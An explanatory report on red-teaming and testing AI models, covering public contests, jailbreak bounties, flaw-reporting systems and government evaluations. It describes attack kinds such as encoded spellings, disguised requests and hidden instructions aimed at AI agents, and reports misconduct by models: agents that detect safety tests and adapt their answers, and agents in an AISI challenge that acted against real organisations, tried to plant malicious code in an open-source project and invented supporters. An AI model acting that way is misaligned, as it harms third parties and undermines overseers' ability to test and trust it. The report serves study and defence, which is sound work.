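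They tested Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama, Cohere's Aya and SEA-LION, a model from the research programme AI Singapore. As at DEF CON, the organisers gave the models code names during the test. Unlike the CDAO, IMDA then published the real names and its instructions to testers and graders in the *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025).

The experts first held workshops to agree on the three kinds of bias that mattered most in each country. India's group added caste, for example, and South Korea's added physical appearance. The testers then prompted the models as ordinary users would, in English and in a regional language. They earned points for covering many kinds of bias, finding several examples of each and avoiding repetition. Annotators decided which submissions to accept, using a written guide for borderline cases.

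The annotators accepted 1,335 of the 2,209 submissions from the November event and 1,887 of the 3,104 sent online, or about 60% of each. Flattering questions worked especially well. A model was more likely to generalise when asked which province had the prettiest people than when asked which had the ugliest.

IMDA reported that in 86% of the successful attempts, the model showed bias in its first reply. This figure is partly a result of the scoring, which encouraged testers to use a single message because such examples are easier to turn into benchmarks.

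Regional languages accounted for 69% of the successes and English for 31%. This does not show that the models were more than twice as biased in regional languages, because the shares also depend on how many examples testers submitted in each language. Suppose testers submit 70 examples in Thai and 30 in English, and annotators accept half of each. Thai would then account for 70% of the successes, even if the model did equally well in both. IMDA warned that the testers' language skills had influenced the result and called its findings "indicative signals".

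IMDA published the full report in February 2025, two months after the testing ended. It planned to build benchmarks from the data and automate more of the work, because human testing and annotation had taken so much labour. India was considering its own exercise. The report doesn't describe changes to any of the four models.

### Newer contests

IMDA held a second challenge in January 2026, this time with the security company Terra Systems. More than 80 invited testers from 14 countries attacked simulated applications that used one model from AI Singapore and one from Google. Each application held a secret piece of text, and testers had three hours to extract as many secrets as they could. The same seven applications appeared in English and in a regional language. Each application was worth up to 500 points, and fewer points as more testers solved it.

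A secret text made grading much simpler than it had been for stereotypes, because a tester either had the text or did not. Everyone solved at least one application in each language, but only six people solved them all. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) gives the share of attempts that succeeded for four broad kinds of attack:

| Kind of attack | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Wording that hides the purpose of the request | 48% | 59% |
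| Unusual spelling or encoding | 22% | 53% |
| Politeness, authority or local custom | 38% | 26% |
| Presenting the request as a routine task | 46% | 47% |

*Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026), a GovInsider article about the challenge, says the applications were "far more secure" in English. The figures support this clearly for attacks that used unusual spellings and less strongly for attacks that hid their purpose. Requests presented as routine tasks worked almost equally well in both languages, and appeals to custom or authority worked better in English. Testers who had solved an application in one language may have known how to approach it in the other.

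The applications also responded inconsistently to the same question, sometimes refusing and sometimes revealing the secret. IMDA therefore published advice in June 2026 that developers should repeat each test many times, check a model's answers before users see them and build separate protections for each language. The applications existed only for the contest, so no developer had a product to fix.

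US officials have played a smaller part in a larger contest, in which Gray Swan, a security company, invited the public to attack AI agents. These are models that carry out tasks such as handling email or writing code. An attacker hides instructions in a web page or message, hoping the agent will obey them when it reads the text. The housing office's web page had a similar weakness.

More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. CAISI (the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), the part of NIST that tests advanced models, helped analyse the results with the UK's AI Security Institute and several AI companies.

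Each model faced an average of about 19,000 attempts, so a single failure is weak evidence. The differences between models are more informative. Some failed much more often than others, and more capable models were not always safer. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models often worked on less resistant ones too, but the reverse was not true. CAISI will receive data from the contest and plans to use it to improve its own tests.

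### Useful breadth or "security theater"?

Supporters of public testing argue that a company's own staff cannot imagine everything its users will ask. Michael Sellitto, a policy official at Anthropic, told CyberScoop at DEF CON that red-teaming at scale was something "you just can't do internally". Carlos Moreno, a participant there who led an arts nonprofit in Tulsa, asked a model about a founder of Oklahoma. The model praised the man's supposed support for Native Americans and left out his part in passing racist laws. A tester who did not know the state's history would probably have accepted the answer. Another participant, Andreas Haupt, found that models were more likely to state falsehoods confidently in German, Haupt's native language, than in English.

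Kennedy and colleagues add that public exercises can help smaller companies that cannot afford their own red teams, and that a public sponsor lets citizens influence which harms developers look for. Singapore's first challenge is the best example, because local experts chose which biases to test for before testing began. But Kennedy and colleagues include people from Humane Intelligence and IMDA, who were judging their own events. None of the published accounts compares the public testers with a company's own team working on the same model, so they don't show how many of the failures outsiders found were new to the developer.

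The main objection comes from Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, who surveyed industry practice and research in 2024 for *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*. They found that people used "red-teaming" for activities with different purposes, targets, methods and consequences for the model. They accept that red-teaming can be valuable, but argue that presenting it as an answer to every AI risk comes close to "security theater", meaning precautions that reassure people without making them much safer.

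*Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), a study by the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, raises a related concern about who benefits. The researchers carried out 26 interviews and observed three public events. They ask whether the public is "an object being secured, or a resource being used". At DEF CON, more than 2,000 people supplied test data to some of the world's richest companies, and three participants won a prize. Hackers who earned nothing from Hack the Pentagon could at least know that the department had fixed the reported flaws.

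Even Cattell, who helped set up the DEF CON events, has become more critical. In 2025 he said that public red-teaming of a model was "not possible" as people then practised it, according to Slashdot's *Hackers Call Current AI Security Testing 'Bullshit'*. He said developers did not properly document what their models were supposed to do, which left testers without a clear standard for failure.

If the events were mainly for show, we would expect plenty of publicity and few consequences. The table compares the events by how soon organisers published results and how they are known to have used them.

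| Exercise | Detailed results | Known follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| DEF CON, August 2023 | After 8 months, without developers' names | Data for companies and researchers |
| ARIA, autumn 2024 | After about 13 months | Plans for a better scoring method |
| CAMLIS, October 2024 | Never published | None made public |
| Pentagon medical test, announced January 2025 | Withheld | Benchmarks and a playbook promised |
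| Singapore, late 2024 | After 2 months | Benchmarks planned, second challenge held |
| Singapore, January 2026 | After 5 months | Advice to developers |

The objection fits the DEF CON event fairly well. Mislove wrote within weeks that the event had demonstrated that external red-teaming "can successfully be adapted at scale", while acknowledging that the organisers were still analysing the results. It had shown that thousands of people would come and that companies could be persuaded to let them test their models, but not yet that this testing made a model safer. The companies' pledges to allow outside testing did not result from the event, because the White House had obtained them beforehand.

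Singapore's record is easier to defend because it published its methods quickly and changed its second challenge after the first. GovInsider reports that IMDA moved from testing models to testing applications because citizens mostly encounter AI through applications. The new format was also easier to grade. These steps improved how the government tests AI, although they are not repairs to a model.

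Companies may have made repairs without announcing them, since they update their models often and rarely explain which report led to which change. Closed testing has left a clearer record in at least one case. CyberScoop reported that in 2025 OpenAI gave the UK's AI Security Institute access to unreleased safeguards and worked with it to improve them. Someone could check for improvement since DEF CON by running the 2,702 accepted conversations again on the same companies' later models. A lower failure rate would show that the models had improved, but not that the event caused the improvement.

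## How does a flaw in an AI model differ from a software bug?

An AI model may fail on one try and succeed on the next, people may disagree about whether it failed at all, and its developer usually can't correct the failure by changing a line of code. Most software bugs are easier to reproduce, agree on and fix, so bug bounties are only a partial guide to testing AI models. They are a much better guide to testing the ordinary software around a model, where many of an AI product's flaws lie.

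Researchers often speak of a model's "flaws" rather than its vulnerabilities, because many flaws do harm without any attacker. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of lawyers who filed court papers citing cases a chatbot had invented. Nobody had attacked the chatbot, but its error harmed the lawyers, their clients and the courts.

### How often does it fail?

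Suppose a housing office's web page has a bug, and a user finds a trick that exposes every application. The trick will work every time until a programmer fixes the page. Now suppose the office replaces the page with a chatbot that can read the whole database but is instructed to discuss only the user's own application. Chatbots normally choose their words partly at random, so the same trick might fail 49 times and then reveal a neighbour's income on the 50th try.

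Say the trick works in 2% of tries. A tester who makes 10 independent tries has an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of seeing only refusals, and so an 18% chance of seeing the failure at least once. For a failure rate *p* and *n* tries:

**chance of seeing the failure at least once = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ**

With 50 tries, the chance rises to 64%. More than a third of testers who tried 50 times would still see nothing wrong.

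Testers can also estimate how high the failure rate could be when a test finds no failures. After 300 tries without a failure, the true rate could still be about 1%, because a chatbot that failed 1% of the time would pass all 300 tries about 5% of the time. Statisticians call this 1% the 95% upper bound. If the office's chatbot had 100,000 conversations a month, a 1% failure rate would mean 1,000 leaks a month.

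These figures assume the tries are independent and resemble real use. Red-teamers choose requests because they expect trouble, and they reword whatever nearly worked, so the model may fail far more often for them than for the public. It may also fail less often for them, if tenants ask questions in ways no tester thought of. Repeating one question 300 times puts a limit on the failure rate for that question only.

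A count of successful attacks is an even worse safety score because, like the language shares in Singapore's first challenge, it also depends on how many attacks people tried. Suppose testers break one chatbot 50 times in 1,000 attempts and another 20 times in 100. The second has fewer recorded failures but failed four times as often. Even the rates mislead if the second chatbot faced more skilful testers. A successful attack still proves that a failure is possible, which may be all a developer needs to know when a single failure could be disastrous.

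A company that pays people to report flaws in its AI models has to decide how reliably an attack must work. OpenAI (2026) rewards people who find text that hijacks a user's AI agent, but only if the attack works at least half the time. This rule spares its staff from investigating flukes. However, it also excludes an attack that works 10% of the time, even though a criminal who tried it on 50 people's agents could expect about five successes.

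### Duplicates and repairs

A security team can usually tell when two people have reported the same software bug, because both reports lead to the same lines of code. Anthropic relies on this in its public bounty, which pays only the first person to report a flaw and pays once for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause.

A model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, and developers can rarely point to the ones responsible for a bad answer. Suppose one tester gets a poison recipe by asking for a bedtime story, and another gets it by asking for a film script. The two testers may have found the same weakness or two different ones. To find out, the developer may have to train the model to resist the first request and then try the second.

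Software repairs often fail, as the Commerce Department's auditors found, but a programmer can at least see what the repair changed. An AI developer can train a model further on examples of the right behaviour, but this may also alter its answers to unrelated questions. The developer can also add a filter that blocks suspicious requests, but a filter that catches more dangerous requests usually blocks more harmless ones too. Anthropic accepted this trade-off when it re-released its Claude Fable 5 model, whose filters are deliberately set to block some harmless questions about computer security.

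Suppose 100 of every 100,000 requests are dangerous. A loose filter blocks 90 of them, along with 1% of the harmless requests, or about 1,000. A strict filter blocks 99, along with 5% of the harmless requests, or about 5,000. The developer has to decide whether blocking nine more dangerous requests is worth blocking another 4,000 harmless ones, a choice the programmer who fixes the housing office's web page doesn't have to make.

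### Who decides that an answer is harmful?

Nobody meant the housing page to show strangers' applications, so its owner would readily agree that this was a flaw. A model's answers are often harder to judge. When McGregor and colleagues judged reports at a 2024 contest, they had to work out whether a chemical formula described a dangerous substance. Some answers were harmful only if the user had bad intentions. Others, such as certain depictions of religious figures, would be illegal in one country and celebrated in another.

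Developers haven't agreed on how to rank severity either. Anthropic has drafted a five-level scale for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) that unlock help with hacking. A jailbreak's score depends on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much effort it requires and how easily others could find it.

On this scale, the same behaviour can go from serious to trivial over time. Anthropic imagines a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021 if no other tool could have found the flaw. Today it would get the lowest rating, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

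### A contest to prove the documentation wrong

The organisers of the August 2024 contest at DEF CON tried to reduce such arguments by judging a model against its developer's own description of it. They were testing a proposal from Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee's paper *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, which defines a flaw as "unexpected model behavior that is outside of the defined intent and scope". AI Village asked participants for "real model evaluations", whereas participants at the 2023 event had looked for single bad answers.

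Participants tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), together with a separate filter called WildGuard. They received a model card, a document describing what a model is for and how well it performs. The organisers had deliberately filled it with claims that the model could not meet. Staff from Ai2 and the nonprofit UL Research Institutes acted as a company receiving reports. They judged whether each reported problem mattered, was supported by the evidence and contradicted the model card.

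One claim was that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups, according to a prize-winner's account published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A single toxic answer doesn't contradict this claim, which allows for failures up to 5% of the time. If the model answers two out of 20 toxic questions, its failure rate in the test is 10%, but a model with a true rate of 5% would do at least that badly 26% of the time. Ten answers to 100 questions would be much stronger evidence against the claim, since a model with a true rate of 5% would do at least that badly only about 3% of the time.

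A tester could still mislead the judges by testing many groups and reporting only the worst result. If a tester asked 100 questions about each of 20 groups, and the model's true rate of toxic answers was 5% for every group, there would be a 44% chance of getting ten or more toxic answers about at least one group by luck. The judges could check for this because the contest's software recorded every prompt and answer.

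Over two days, 495 people produced 200 reports and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 available. The judges sent most reports back at the first check, usually because a report gave only one example of a known kind of failure. To keep people interested, the judges began offering $50 for an interesting single example and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. Participants then began mass-producing jailbreaks for $50 each, and by the end of the first day the judges had stopped paying for single examples.

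These changes frustrated one security engineer, who had relied heavily on jailbreaks. After several talks with the judges, the engineer learned to demonstrate systematic failures and earned $2,350, more than anyone could have made from a few lucky prompts. The judges also began to require English because they had struggled to grade answers in Japanese and Korean. This made grading manageable but excluded failures in other languages, which Singapore's testers looked for three months later.

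The winner who wrote for CSET had also started with a jailbreak, which worked by switching between languages. After talking with an organiser, the winner realised that the real target was the model card. The card did not say whether OLMo was suitable for legal advice, so the winner asked OLMo to summarise Nevada's "AI Sanitation Bill", which does not exist. OLMo supplied a bill number and described the bill's purpose. The winner had eight prompts but the judges wanted 20 different ones, so the winner invented more legal documents, and won the prize for best single submission.

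Those 20 prompts showed that OLMo was unsuitable for a whole kind of use, but not how often it would mislead ordinary users, because the winner chose prompts that were likely to work. Ai2 responded by adding a warning to the model card that OLMo could not replace qualified professionals. The warning did not stop OLMo from generating fictitious laws, and it protects only people who read it. McGregor and colleagues also expected the reports to improve later versions of OLMo and WildGuard.

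McGregor and colleagues also concluded that testers can't show that a model falls short of its purpose until the developer has stated that purpose. They noted that Ai2 had already ruled out legal advice, but in a document that participants had not seen. Developers usually present a model as good for almost everything and then rule out uses that go wrong. McGregor and colleagues suggest that developers also list the uses for which there is evidence of safety, and forbid any use for which they have nobody qualified to judge reports.

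If reports are judged this way, a company can avoid flaws by promising very little. The contest's organisers made ambitious claims on purpose, but a company's lawyers would probably prefer modest ones. Judging also took a lot of work, because the judges treated each report like a short scientific paper and spent much of the event explaining to participants what good evidence looked like. For future contests, they recommended a report template, public examples of successful reports and a way for testers to label each answer as safe or unsafe.

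### What companies will pay for

Most companies that sell AI products have not adapted their disclosure policies to AI. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 such companies and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% mentioned AI flaws in their policies.

The companies that did were much more willing to accept flaws that resembled ordinary security problems. They treated unauthorised access to data as within scope in all nine mentions, jailbreaks in 3 of 11, and hallucinations, a model's confident falsehoods, in 1 of 7. Companies that excluded a type of AI failure most often said that it had no clear effect on security or that the model was behaving as expected. Some added that they could not reproduce such failures consistently, or could not patch them.

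The largest developers follow a similar pattern. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that Google's bug bounty programme excludes jailbreaks. In *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Google tells people to report harmful content through the product's feedback button instead, because the button records the model version and other details staff need. Anthropic gives an email address for such reports.

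Developers pay for some jailbreaks, mostly in programmes they control closely. OpenAI (2026) offers selected researchers up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats its safeguards across a whole set of dangerous biology questions. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes an earlier invitation-only programme, which offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks that could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear knowledge.

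| Programme | Open to | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Google's AI bounty | Public | Excluded |
| Anthropic's main bounty | Public | Excluded |
| OpenAI's safety bounty | Public | Excluded |
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Selected applicants | Universal ones, up to $50,000 |
| Anthropic's earlier safeguards bounty | Invited researchers | Universal ones, up to $25,000 |

It makes sense to pay most for the failures that could do the most harm, and excluding single jailbreaks avoids the flood of submissions that the OLMo judges faced. But someone who shows that a chatbot gives worse medical advice to women would probably earn nothing from any of these programmes. OpenAI also makes participants in its biology bounty sign a non-disclosure agreement, so the public may learn little about what they find.

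### One flaw, several companies

An attack that works on one company's model often works on others. In *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (Stanford HAI, 2025), Stanford researcher Ruth Appel attributes this to similar training data and designs. Similarly, a flaw in shared software such as curl affects every application that includes it. But curl's maintainers can write one fix for everyone to install, while each AI company has to fix its own model. A company that receives a report also has little commercial reason to warn its rivals.

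In 2025, Appel, Shayne Longpre of MIT and colleagues proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws, along with safe harbour for the people who report them. They also proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass reports to the affected companies and keep a public record of the companies' responses. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how such a centre could use tags to sort reports. For example, Meta could subscribe to every report about its Llama 3.3 model, and a government agency could subscribe to every report of a flaw that affects cybersecurity.

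A useful report about the housing chatbot would name the underlying model and its version, and state whether the tester used the office's website or an app. It would include the exact words that made the chatbot fail, how many times the tester tried them, and how many of those tries produced the failure. Most existing forms collect only the model's name, so the developer might test a different version and see nothing wrong.

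*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Their forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems allowed anonymous reports. The researchers found little evidence that AI developers published reports or shared them with competitors. They concluded that AI flaw reporting was "decades behind" software flaw reporting.

They then built FLARE-AI, a website that turns one set of answers into a standard report for many recipients. Only six questions are required, and people who can give details can answer more. One of the opening questions is about child sexual abuse material, because possessing the evidence can be a crime, a problem that people who report software bugs rarely face. The site does not accept such evidence and directs anyone who has it to the proper authorities.

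FLARE-AI, a site for reporting AI flaws, was still a demonstration when it opened to the public on July 1, 2026, and could deliver reports to only a few organisations (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*). Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations through the existing forms could take a day or more. The designers have not yet measured whether the site leads to more reports or faster repairs.

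One of its connections is to the CERT Coordination Center, which has long helped software companies deal with shared vulnerabilities. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that the centre's staff can check which other products have the same flaw, alert their makers and give the flaw a public identification number. The CERT centre could do much of what Longpre and colleagues wanted from a new coordination centre, at least for flaws that its staff recognise as security problems.

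Other new channels are narrower. In July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for sharing and patching software flaws that AI discovers, as the title of Hale (2026), *White House launches 'Gold Eagle' cybersecurity clearinghouse*, indicates. In August an industry alliance proposed a system for sharing AI security incidents, according to Channel Insider's *Open Secure AI Alliance Proposes SAFE Framework for AI Security Incidents*. Neither appears to be meant for someone who finds that a chatbot repeats a stereotype or invents a law.

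### How much of this is ordinary security work?

According to Piao and colleagues, some security researchers think AI flaws need no special treatment because the outcome matters more than the method. If a stranger can read private data, the system has a vulnerability, whether the stranger used a database command or manipulated a chatbot.

The housing chatbot supports this view. The office's worst mistake was to let the chatbot read everyone's applications. A programmer can require each tenant to log in and then give the chatbot only that tenant's record. After that, no wording can get the chatbot to reveal a neighbour's income, and testers can check the login as they would on any other website.

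Some of the problems at the OLMo contest also came from the software around the model. The organisers had connected WildGuard more permissively than the judges had expected. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the software sent it back to OLMo with an instruction to refuse, and OLMo sometimes answered anyway. A programmer could have made the software refuse automatically.

AI companies have many ordinary flaws to fix. OpenAI's separate security bounty rewarded reports of 409 vulnerabilities between April 2023 and March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Google had paid more than $430,000 for vulnerabilities in its AI products before it started its new programme, SecurityWeek reports. The bounties mostly excluded other kinds of flaws, so these totals don't show what share of the companies' flaws were ordinary ones.

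Restricting an AI agent's access is harder when the agent needs that access to be useful. An agent that answers email has to read messages from strangers, any of which may contain hidden instructions. Its developer can require the user's approval before the agent sends anything, which limits the damage those instructions can do but makes the agent slower to use.

Transluce, an organisation that tests AI systems, handles security vulnerabilities differently from most other AI failures. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* defines a security vulnerability as a reproducible problem that people widely agree is undesirable, that could soon lead to concrete harm and that has a feasible technical fix. The definition covers most traditional security flaws and a few of the most severe jailbreaks. Transluce tells developers about these before publishing them, and classes most other failures as "behavioral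 flaws".

The housing chatbot could have behavioural flaws even if its security were perfect. It might tell a tenant they can't apply because of a law that doesn't exist, or give more helpful answers to people who write fluent English. To find such flaws, the office would have to decide what counts as good advice, then ask the chatbot the same questions many times, worded in the different ways tenants might ask them.

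## How do governments test the most capable AI models now, and what part do outsiders play?

The US and British governments test the most capable AI models with small teams of experts, who get access through voluntary agreements with developers, often before release. Outsiders help build the tests, attack models in contests and review what went wrong. AI models can now do much of the technical attacking, so outsiders matter most where a test depends on knowing a language, a profession or a place.

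### Early access by agreement

In the United States, NIST's testing centre, CAISI, signs agreements with willing developers. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI can examine models before and after release. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, ExecutiveGov reports. It looks mainly for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

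Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weakened safeguards or none. If a model refuses to help break into a power company's network, it may lack the skill, or a filter may have blocked it. Evaluators need to know which, because a criminal may later find a way around the filter.

President Donald Trump added a second arrangement on June 2, 2026, in an executive order on AI innovation and security. The order requires federal agencies to develop classified tests of hacking ability and to decide how well a model must do to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director then determines whether a model qualifies. If it does, its developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who get the model next.

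Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) describes the 30 days as coming before a model's broader release. The law firms Taft, in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, and Pillsbury read the order more precisely. They say the period comes before trusted partners get the model, so the public may have to wait longer. TechTarget reports that an earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days.

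The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the White House also said it was not overseeing AI models, because that would chill free speech and innovation. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, called the result a licensing system in practice. Developers may therefore not feel free to refuse a voluntary test.

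Anyone could read the scope of Hack the Pentagon, but outsiders can't find out what qualifies a model as a covered frontier model. The government has good reasons to hide the test questions, since developers could train their models on them and attackers could learn from them. Hiding how the system works is harder to justify. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

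The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also receives models under voluntary agreements, Country News reports. It tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, 2026, about a week before the launch, and published results on December 1. If the tests had revealed a serious problem, OpenAI would have had only days to fix it without delaying the release.

AISI has become more open about its work. Raconteur, a business magazine, once counted only two detailed evaluations that AISI had published. In 2026 the institute published a technical report on its hardest hacking test and another on a serious failure of its own.

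### A task force without CISA

In October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", using his preferred name for AI. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, Federal Trade Commission Chairman Andrew Ferguson and two other officials would lead it, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). The group adopted a charter on October 15 that gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI.

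At that meeting, it commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers but did not discuss new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, will build a system for AI companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The group's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

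CISA, which runs the shared platform for reports from outside researchers, was missing from the announcement, although the June order had given it work to do (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). A month later, experts warned that without CISA the group could struggle to work with the companies that run critical infrastructure (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*). CISA has lost many of its staff and may be helping out of public view. But it knows how to receive reports from strangers, whereas Michael's system is for AI companies, so a researcher who finds a dangerous failure in a released model has no obvious place in it.

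### What a closed test can do that a crowd can't

The table compares state testing with public exercises like those at DEF CON and in Singapore.

| | State experts | Open crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Unreleased models, often with safeguards removed | Models that developers agree to offer, or that anyone can download |
| Secrecy | Can handle dangerous or classified material | Must avoid it |
| Skill | Specialists in hacking, biology and chemistry | Mixed, with wide knowledge of languages, jobs and places |
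| Independence | Depends on developers' cooperation | Usually depends on it too |
| Legitimacy | Comes from an elected government, but few people can check the work | More people can take part, but they don't represent the public |

Closed testing has a clear advantage when the subject is dangerous. To learn whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent, a tester has to know at which step amateurs usually fail and judge whether the model's advice would get them past it. Nobody should run that test with a room of 2,000 people or publish the best answers. AISI argued in 2024 that state bodies can also draw on national security information that other evaluators lack.

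Neither government testers nor outside ones are very independent. A developer can withhold its next model from a state institute that embarrasses it, and the companies at DEF CON in 2023 reviewed the organisers' report before publication. To its credit, AISI has published results that were awkward for OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI itself. The NSA's role in the US system is more troubling, because the agency may want to use a skilled hacking model itself as well as keep it from others.

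Secrecy also lets a few officials decide which failures matter. In Singapore, by contrast, local experts chose which biases testers would look for. Because CAISI tests for national security risks, its tests won't show whether a model gives worse medical advice to women, however good its evaluators are.

### Contractors, contests and a promised hackathon

Some outsiders work inside the closed system. AISI built its hardest hacking test with SpecterOps, an American security company, and after its own failure it planned an independent review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Developers also hire or invite outsiders. By OpenAI's own account, people inside and outside the company attacked GPT-6 Astra's safeguards before release, and the company retries old jailbreaks on the new model. Most public exercises lack this follow-up testing.

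Governments can recruit many outside testers by backing a contest that someone else runs. Raconteur credits AISI with testing 22 anonymised models in 1.8 million attempts, which produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. These figures match a public contest that Gray Swan ran in 2025 with AISI's backing, so the contestants apparently made the attempts. About one attempt in 29 succeeded, and every model failed at least once. The contestants supplied far more attacks than an institute's staff could have written, but because the models were anonymous, a hospital could not have used the results to choose the safer of two models.

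The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 promised a hackathon in which people from American universities would test AI systems for security flaws and other weaknesses. It is unclear whether this has taken place. It would be open to a narrower group than DEF CON, where an arts administrator from Tulsa could question a chatbot about Oklahoma.

### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network for testing how well AI models can hack. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. Unlike AISI's earlier simulated networks, Zero Energy had no planted route in for models to find. A model started with network access but no login for the company's Windows systems, and had to gain administrator control of the research department's computers without human help.

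AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two models succeeded in every run they completed. The times and costs below come from Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

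The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). A model had first completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network only that April.

Twelve successes in twelve runs are good evidence of reliability. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of solving all twelve. But the result applies only to Zero Energy, and that network had weaknesses that a real company's might not. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' protections, and no security staff were watching for intruders. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected systems more easily than AISI had intended,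 and repeating the test would not have revealed this advantage.

Irregular, another tester, reached a more cautious conclusion about GPT-6 Astra. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved every task in simulated network attacks, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Yet in all 11 completed runs, GPT-6 Astra beat Zero Energy, which AISI describes as having strong security controls. The two organisations may have meant different things by "hardened", or given the model different amounts of time. A government that relied on only one of them could have overestimated or underestimated the danger.

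Zero Energy weakens the case for using human crowds to measure technical hacking skill. Few penetration testers would work 15 hours for $168, and an AI model can attempt the same attack a dozen times. But people spent five months designing the network. They will also have to design the next one, because a test that the best models always pass can't show which is better.

### When a model recognises a test

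A test of behaviour is useful only if the model behaves the same way in ordinary use. OpenAI says its newer models can often detect when they are being tested (AIAIAI.FYI, *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers*, 2026). A model that detects a test may give the answer it predicts evaluators want. Inconsistent data or an unrealistic reply from a simulated tool can reveal the test.

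AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models easy to oversee are weakening. In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test. This makes a good result harder to trust, even though a model that considers the possibility doesn't necessarily behave differently.

Suppose a model breaks a rule 2% of the time when it takes a situation to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 96% of tests, evaluators will see it break the rule in only 0.08% of them, a rate 25 times too low. Even in 1,000 tests, they would have a 45% chance of seeing no failures. Running more tests of the same kind would make their estimate more precise, but it would still centre on 0.08%.

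People who know a job well can help here because they know what the work looks like. A military doctor's notes contain abbreviations, gaps and irrelevant details that an evaluator might not think to invent. But a crowd's tests aren't automatically more realistic. Someone competing for points by asking a chatbot for a hidden credit card number is obviously testing it. Evaluators can also watch how models behave after release, which requires access to private conversations or reports from users.

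### Agents that left the test

A model may also mistake a real situation for a test. In July 2026 AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, AI agents acted against real people or organisations on the internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to support it. AISI found no resulting harm. It could not say how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario.

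Nine of the ten runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21% of its 43 runs), and one involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3% of its 35). But the runs weren't independent, because some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left online. The instructions in some runs also wrongly implied that the challenge had no legitimate solution.

Alspach (2026), in *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*, compares the incident with earlier ones in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke free of their constraints. AISI's agents did not need to break out, since the institute had deliberately given them internet access to download tools and had not told them what they were forbidden to do there, as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes. In Anthropic's tests, the instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Both AISI and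 Anthropic failed to set limits and enforce them.

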